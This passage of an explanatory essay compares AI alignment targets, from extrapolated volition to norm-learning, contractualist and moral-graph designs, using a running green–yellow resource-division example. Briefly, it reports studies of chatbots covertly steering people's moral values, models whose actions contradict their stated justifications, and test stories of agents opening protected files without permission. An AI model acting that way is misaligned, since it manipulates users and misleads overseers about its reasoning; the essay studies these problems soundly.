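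Arbital relies more on the strength of people's wishes. A small number of people who care deeply about animals could protect them if most others didn't much mind. This would help yellows if a fifth unit mattered more to them than a sixth mattered to greens. Counting strength would not help against a majority that greatly enjoyed mistreating others, so Arbital adds a vote by the extrapolated contributors to the project. If they reject the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everybody else's welfare if given unchecked power. A green who takes 6 and leaves 4 doesn't ignore yellows' welfare altogether, so her wish would probably still count.

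Bargaining among the extrapolated people brings back the problem of the baseline. Thomas Cederborg, who analyses AIs that take their goal from the global population in *a problem shared by many different alignment targets*, found a serious flaw in a version of Bostrom's parliament where a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the members fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else. If the others value a good future at 1 and this hell at −100, then even if they all want the same good future, disagreement gives them a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the hell, for an average of −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for being left unharmed. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and says that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself,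 isn't smart enough to implement the proposal.

### Bostrom's moral targets

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats extrapolated volition as a form of indirect normativity, in which designers tell an AI how to find its goal without stating the goal. He also considers an AI that would try to discover what is morally right and do it. If the 6–4 convention is unfair whatever anyone thinks, this AI would have a reason to end it even if every improved green wanted 6. In *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a guide to this part of the book, Katja Grace notes that aiming an AI at what is morally right requires moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If realism is false, the designers need a backup instruction.

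The target could also be disastrous for people if realism is true. Suppose the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", which is whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are unlikely to be that efficient, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom also discusses an AI that would follow humanity's extrapolated volition within the limits of what is morally permissible. But on this moral theory only the best action is permissible, so adopting that target instead wouldn't save anyone.

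Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He thinks someone could make this choice and still give morality great weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), replies that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. If 10²⁴ beings live there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, he argues, the good done elsewhere doesn't excuse that, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by citing the billions of people he didn't kill. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way but denies that someone who acts on it gives morality great weight.

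Grace doubts that we need to choose between the two targets in advance. If people care about objective morality, their extrapolated wishes would already lead the AI to investigate it. The targets differ when people learn what is right and still don't want to do it, because an AI following their volition would then do what they wanted. The yellows would be better off with an AI aimed at morality if the split really is wrong, but they can't know beforehand what else that AI would find to be right.

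Starting from moral intuitions is risky whichever target we choose if those intuitions reflect past bargaining power, as Binmore thinks our sense of fairness does. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that the evolved origins of moral beliefs make it harder even to state the problem of aligning AI with our values. They favour a parliamentary approach.

### How much agreement to expect

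Yudkowsky is fairly hopeful that improved wishes would cohere. Many disagreements rest on mistakes that knowledge and thought would correct, and he expects hatreds to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so those wishes would cancel, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes would add up. Similarly, the greens' and yellows' wishes for a larger share might cancel, leaving the AI to follow the people in both groups who want fair terms. But with 70 greens and 30 yellows, the selfish wishes would not cancel completely.

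Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to expect much less agreement. People with different values now agree that health and wealth matter, largely because both help with almost any aim. That agreement may not last once people have plenty of both. Pressure to conform also hides disagreement. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles.

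If there are no objective moral truths, Forethought expects even careful thinkers to diverge, because ethics contains many "free parameters". Two people who both want to maximise pleasure may disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The procedure for improving one's views has free parameters too, as Carlsmith found, including how far to move from one's starting point. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe that any one procedure is objectively correct.

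If moral realism is true, people are more likely to come to share moral beliefs, but the truth might seem alien to most of them. They could learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they don't want to be moved by it. A green who suspects that reflection would lead her to give up a unit has a motive to reflect less. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

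The essay places more hope in trade. If most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a few want to maximise total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both could be very satisfied. Such bargains work best when people care about different things. Greens and yellows disagree about the same unit, so they have less to trade, and what each can offer depends on the shares they already have. A yellow who wanted equal treatment would have to give up some of her 4 units to get it.

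### Whether the decision can wait

The best argument for extrapolated volition is that it lets designers postpone some moral decisions until people know more. According to Arbital, ancient Greeks who programmed their values into a superintelligence would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. We may be making mistakes that seem just as natural to us. People who disagree about the right values could still agree on a way of finding them, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment. Agreement may be easiest before anyone knows the result.

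Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining cautious al-Qaeda programmers and asking what advice he would give them. They would ignore advice to abandon Islam, just as he would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. But each could advise the other to distrust their present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares similarly recommends handing the moral choice to a better decision process, so that whoever builds the AI is less tempted to impose personal wishes.

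Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He allowed that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He would accept any of them that made the world a nice place to live. Yellows might be less willing to do so if one definition led to a 6–4 split and another to 5–5.

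The objection doesn't make every commitment equally bad, because some are easier to reverse. Yudkowsky starts from humanity as a whole because people acting together could later choose to give each individual complete control over their own affairs. If the AI started by giving individuals that control, nobody could change the arrangement for everyone. Similarly, designers might wrongly build in the rule that custom decides fair shares. Extrapolated greens and yellows could reject that rule if both had a say and the AI let them revise it. If the designers counted only greens, yellows would depend on greens to correct the mistake.

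Arbital no longer recommends extrapolated volition for the first very advanced AI. It suggests first building one with a limited task, and attempting the full proposal only when designers are extremely confident of their methods. Several 2026 papers keep part of the idea but change what designers settle in advance. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) warns that fixed values can lock in a mistaken morality and that values free to evolve can drift until we no longer recognise them as moral. It proposes preserving a few fundamental values and letting the others change. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts extrapolated volition as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and expects many AI systems and many human goals.

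*Position* (2026), which calls for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down". If improved people approved of a kindly deception, the AI would deceive. The paper would instead hold AI to a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override, because nearly everyone needs these to achieve their aims. Honesty would make the AI useful to a yellow who asked how the 6–4 convention began, but lawfulness would make it less useful if the convention had become law.

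Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its AI model, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. A commentary in Lawfare compares the constitution's preference for balanced perspectives over advocacy with Rawls's search for principles that people with different worldviews could accept. It also points out that many ethical traditions put family or collective harmony above individual autonomy, and that Anthropic itself calls the framework "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Balance can help greens and yellows understand each other's case, but they still have to decide who gets the sixth unit. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds the framing of extrapolated volition unhelpful and looks instead to what people treat as appropriate.

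## AI targets that start from existing norms

An AI that did whatever greens and yellows already treat as appropriate would help greens get 6 units and advise yellows to ask for 4. Several groups of researchers still recommend starting from existing norms, partly because it is easier to find out what people do now than what they would want after long reflection. Most of these proposals add a check on the norms, and how well yellows would do depends largely on the check.

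### Learning what people treat as appropriate

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues mostly at Google DeepMind, defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Sanctions are words or actions that express approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when strangers throughout a large group conventionally use sanctions to encourage it or discourage the alternative. On this definition, asking for 4 becomes a norm for yellows once onlookers routinely scold any who ask for 5, whether or not they deserve it.

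Language models have made such norms easier for machines to follow. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can already infer that somebody probably wants the phone back, so the robot's owner can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against extrapolated volition. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, even if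 people never agree on values.

Their main evidence is that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. This can't show what people would believe under ideal conditions, since nobody has lived under them. It better supports the view that designers shouldn't count on agreement. Yudkowsky's proposal already allows for some disagreement, because his AI would act only on wishes that cohere.

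Their own design uses information about the situation, such as the region, the user's role and local holidays, along with people's approval and disapproval. Communities adapt the AI to their own norms, the AI keeps learning from feedback, and users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over it. The AI then behaves in ways that suit the setting. For example, an assistant for comedy writers might make a mildly offensive joke that would be out of place in technical support.

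This approach involves very little idealization, since the AI responds to the approval people actually give. But communities must respect "broader societal constraints", and the company that supplies the underlying model keeps some basic safety rules in place. Someone has to choose these limits, and people's existing norms may not determine how to choose them.

Leibo and colleagues say this isn't relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions stop disagreements from turning into destructive conflict. That standard doesn't help the yellows much, because the 6–4 convention prevents conflict. They also note that a society can be stable when many people only act as if they agree with its rules, and they list upholding a social hierarchy, as in a caste system, among different cultures' conceptions of fairness. The earlier paper concedes that appropriateness can also "stabilize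 bad behavior".

Sharing authority could protect yellows if one of the authorities took their side. The 2025 paper mentions the US federal government's enforcement of desegregation, which made people obey a law they disliked. A government could impose 5–5 in the same way, but the framework doesn't specify when it should.

### Conventions that language models create themselves

A system that learns from conventions also needs a way to identify whose conventions they are. Language models increasingly interact with one another and can form their own conventions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments on populations of 24 copies of a model. In each round, two copies each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each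 copy had a record of its last five rounds, but the instructions didn't mention a wider population. With ten letters to choose from, every population settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models.

The researchers then offered only Q and M. Copies with no history chose each about equally often, so one might expect half the populations to settle on each.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
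|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | none | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 46% | 67% |

The bias came from how the models reacted to failure. A copy of Llama 3.1 that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time. One that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Claude's result, a 26–14 split, is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

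The last two columns show what happened when some agents always chose the rival letter. In the Llama 3 trials of this test, one such agent among 48 was enough to overturn Q. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q even without any such agents.

The experiment used old models, and it is closer to driving on the right than to dividing 10 units because nobody loses when everyone says M. But the results are a serious problem for a target made of conventions alone. If AI agents bargained on behalf of greens and yellows, they could create a 6–4 custom together even if testing each agent by itself found no preference for either group. Models that later learned from this custom would treat it as appropriate. Someone who controlled a few stubborn agents might also be able to choose the custom. A designer who objects to any of this needs a standard other than what the population does.

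### Standards that affected people could accept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should follow the standards of its role, and they base those standards on agreement. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting the user's choices and refusing to harm other people. They point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not how much they would personally like it, so their ratings are evidence about standards.

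This design starts with people's judgments and the norms for a role. Those affected by the system then negotiate a set of standards for that kind of system. Where negotiation would be too slow or expensive, the AI can follow the norms that people *would* agree to. Working out what people would agree to and deciding what makes an agreement fair both involve idealization.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know that many norms are oppressive and shape what people want. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, because the majority may not notice it. For example, if most raters are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, counting every rating equally will produce a system that repeats them. In some cases, designers might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would help a yellow whose complaint nobody had asked about, but it wouldn't settle the dispute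 if a green objected just as strongly to losing her sixth unit.

The paper leaves open which conditions make an agreement fair. It may be enough that everyone gains relative to an initially fair bargaining position, as in Gauthier's theory, or the parties may have to justify the terms to one another, as in Scanlon's. The paper tentatively favours the second condition. If greens can honestly earn 2 units on their own, the choice between these conditions could decide whether yellows get 4 or 5. Where people can't agree and have little effect on one another, the paper proposes letting each run their own AI. That wouldn't suit greens and yellows, because they are dividing the same 10 units.

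Later work has looked at how such standards should change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix the target when developers collect people's ratings, so the model keeps following those ratings as people's views change. If yellows won equal shares next year, a model trained this year might still recommend 4.

### Cheap rules in place of costly bargains

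Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, also think an AI should do what the affected people would agree to, but stress that working this out takes time and computing power. They think many rules are low-effort approximations to such agreements. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m. because most neighbours would want that on most nights. But if every neighbour is invited to a New Year's Eve party and consents to it, an AI that understands the ban's purpose can see a case for an exception.

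Their AI has a set of methods, which range from arranging a real negotiation, through simulating one, to applying a stored rule. Its inputs are the situation, the people affected and whatever it knows about their interests. It picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under *m*) − (cost of using *m*)

The output is an action or a rule. The product is the one that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes.

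Suppose greens and yellows would get nothing without an agreement. The product of their shares is 24 under the customary 6–4 split and 25 under equal division. If the AI knows that simulating a bargain would lead it to equal division, it should run the simulation only if the extra computing counts for less than the gain of 1. Otherwise, it should keep the 6–4 convention. A designer could avoid this trade-off by having the AI simulate the bargain once and store the answer as a rule for thousands of meetings. But if greens can get 2 units without an agreement, even a perfect simulation gives 6–4, because that is then the Nash solution.

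Levine and colleagues tested the approach on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. In the 120 hard stories, breaking the rule did little harm and benefited everyone, while in the 120 easy ones it did more harm and helped only the rule-breaker. One prompt told the models to apply simple rules, another to simulate a bargain, and a third to choose between these methods, while a fourth just asked for an answer.

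All four prompts gave nearly perfect results on the easy stories. On the hard ones, models that applied rules were often wrong, while those that simulated a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Letting the models choose gave results in between and most clearly helped o4-mini, the smallest model.

An answer counted as "right" if it matched the one the researchers had set by asking what would benefit everyone. The experiment shows that models can apply this standard when told to, but not that real people would accept the results. In the bargaining prompt, the researchers asked the models to imagine people with perfect information and unlimited time, and to "Ignore all prior assumptions about rights, virtue, and so on." This idealization removes some of the beliefs a person might use to object.

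The prompt that offered a choice also told models to simulate a bargain only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule. In a society that has always divided goods 6–4, meetings between greens and yellows are standard cases, so models would apply the custom without examining it. The researchers do want the AI to reconsider rules when circumstances or people's interests change, but that would not help the yellows, for whom nothing has changed.

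### Asking people which values are wiser

Simulated bargainers can't object if a designer misrepresents them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) consulted real people instead. Their method, moral graph elicitation, comes closer to a reflective-endorsement test than the other proposals do.

The study recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl who is considering an abortion should do. The model GPT-4 asked them what they would pay attention to in answering, and summarized this as a value on a card. It then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

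When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle. An AI could use the graph to find the wisest value for each context.

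Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. The method may also help minorities with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, though it fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

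The word "wiser" introduces idealization, and GPT-4 considerably influenced how people applied it. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives more reason for concern. Its chatbot asked people to explain their moral ratings, offered another perspective and steered them towards a small change, but had instructions not to tell them openly to change the rating. This could feel to participants much like an interview that helps them discover what they value.

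How a value is defined also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues classify statements that defend one social arrangement over another as ideological, and the interviewer looks for a personal value behind them. A yellow who said "Greens and yellows should get equal shares" would therefore have to talk about her own choices. She might end up with a card about listening to people who seldom speak up, which many greens could endorse without giving up a unit. The researchers admit that their method cannot resolve conflicts that are really about power, and suggest using separate models or a vote for those.

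*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the method as one way to represent values in more detail than preferences or slogans do. The goal is for these values to keep their meaning as they pass between people, AI systems and institutions. For yellows, carrying the values into institutions matters most, because an AI that understands their complaint can't by itself change what greens demand.

### Letting models do the reflecting

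Other researchers have language models carry out some of the reflection. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes using reflective equilibrium to align models, so that developers don't have to specify the right values perfectly at the start. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) builds on earlier formal models, such as Beisbart's, to develop algorithms that run on language models and make their judgments more coherent. The paper reports that the algorithms also make the language models more accurate and truthful.

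That is encouraging for questions with known answers. But supporters of custom and supporters of equality have no shared standard for checking answers about fair shares, and in Beisbart's example the two end states can tie. If a model had learned mostly from people who accept the 6–4 convention, making its judgments fit together could simply produce a tidier defence of that convention.

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) adds that optimization is a poor substitute for reflective equilibrium, because an algorithm searches for the best way to meet an objective that someone has already specified. In reflective equilibrium, people can revise the principles themselves.

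Models also don't always act on the reasons they give. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and Singh (2026) scored answers to moral dilemmas using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most human answers fall in the fourth stage, which appeals to law and social order. Models' answers fell overwhelmingly in the fifth and sixth, which appeal to principles beyond law and social order, regardless of model size or prompting. But some models systematically chose actions that didn't match their justifications. Such a model could argue for equal shares and then advise a yellow to ask for 4. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) varied only the prompt's framing of the same moral scenario, and concludes that models first need to reproduce their own reasoning consistently.

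Having several models argue doesn't remove the problem. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated everyday dilemmas while another model recorded which of 48 values they appealed to. When two models came to agree, the values they appealed to had also become more similar, and models that changed their verdict often took up values their opponent had raised first. This looks like persuasion, but the format of the debate also affects the verdicts, as the title indicates, so whoever chose the format for simulated greens and yellows could affect what they agreed to.

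*Justice After Identity* (2026) considers putting a language model in Rawls's original position. A model has no class or race to forget, unlike a rich person, who would still have a lifetime's experience of being rich behind the veil of ignorance. The paper warns that the model is still influenced by the culture whose writing it learned from. Some groups may have written far more of that text than others.

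### Bad customs, moral change and the designers' values

The table compares the main designs with extrapolated volition.

| Design | Protection against bad customs | Room for moral change | What designers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Strong if improved wishes agree, little if they conflict | Can run far ahead of current opinion | Whose wishes count and how to improve them |
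| Appropriateness | Shared authority and basic safety rules | Follows changes in approval | The safety rules and whose feedback counts |
| Negotiated standards | Objections from those affected | People can renegotiate | Who is affected and what makes terms fair |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Simulated bargains in unusual, important cases | The AI can replace outdated rules | The baseline and when to bargain |
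| Moral graph | Participants' judgments about wisdom | People can add values and arrows | What counts as a value and how to ask |

Extrapolated volition is the most promising way to correct a custom that nearly everyone accepts but would reject if they knew more. An AI that learned only from current approval would have no reason to question such a custom. If greens and yellows would still disagree after reflection, extrapolated volition loses most of this advantage. Negotiated standards may then do more for yellows, because they can give extra weight to the people a custom harms.

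Designs that follow existing norms can change as people do, including for the worse. If greens began to demand 7 and onlookers came to approve, an AI that continually learned what was appropriate would adapt to that too. A moral graph is harder to change in this way, because people have to judge the new value wiser than the old one. Its makers hope that a superintelligence could one day propose new values for humans to check, which would let the graph go beyond current moral opinion with people's agreement.

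The designers' values still influence the AI in all of these designs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that trying to build one AI to satisfy everyone's preferences would probably lead to "a tyranny of creator values", but the designers of a negotiation also have to decide who takes part. People can see and dispute such choices more easily, though. A yellow can find out that nobody interviewed her neighbours, or trace a value in the graph back to the people who proposed it. She would find it much harder to show that an AI was wrong about what she would want after a thousand years of reflection.
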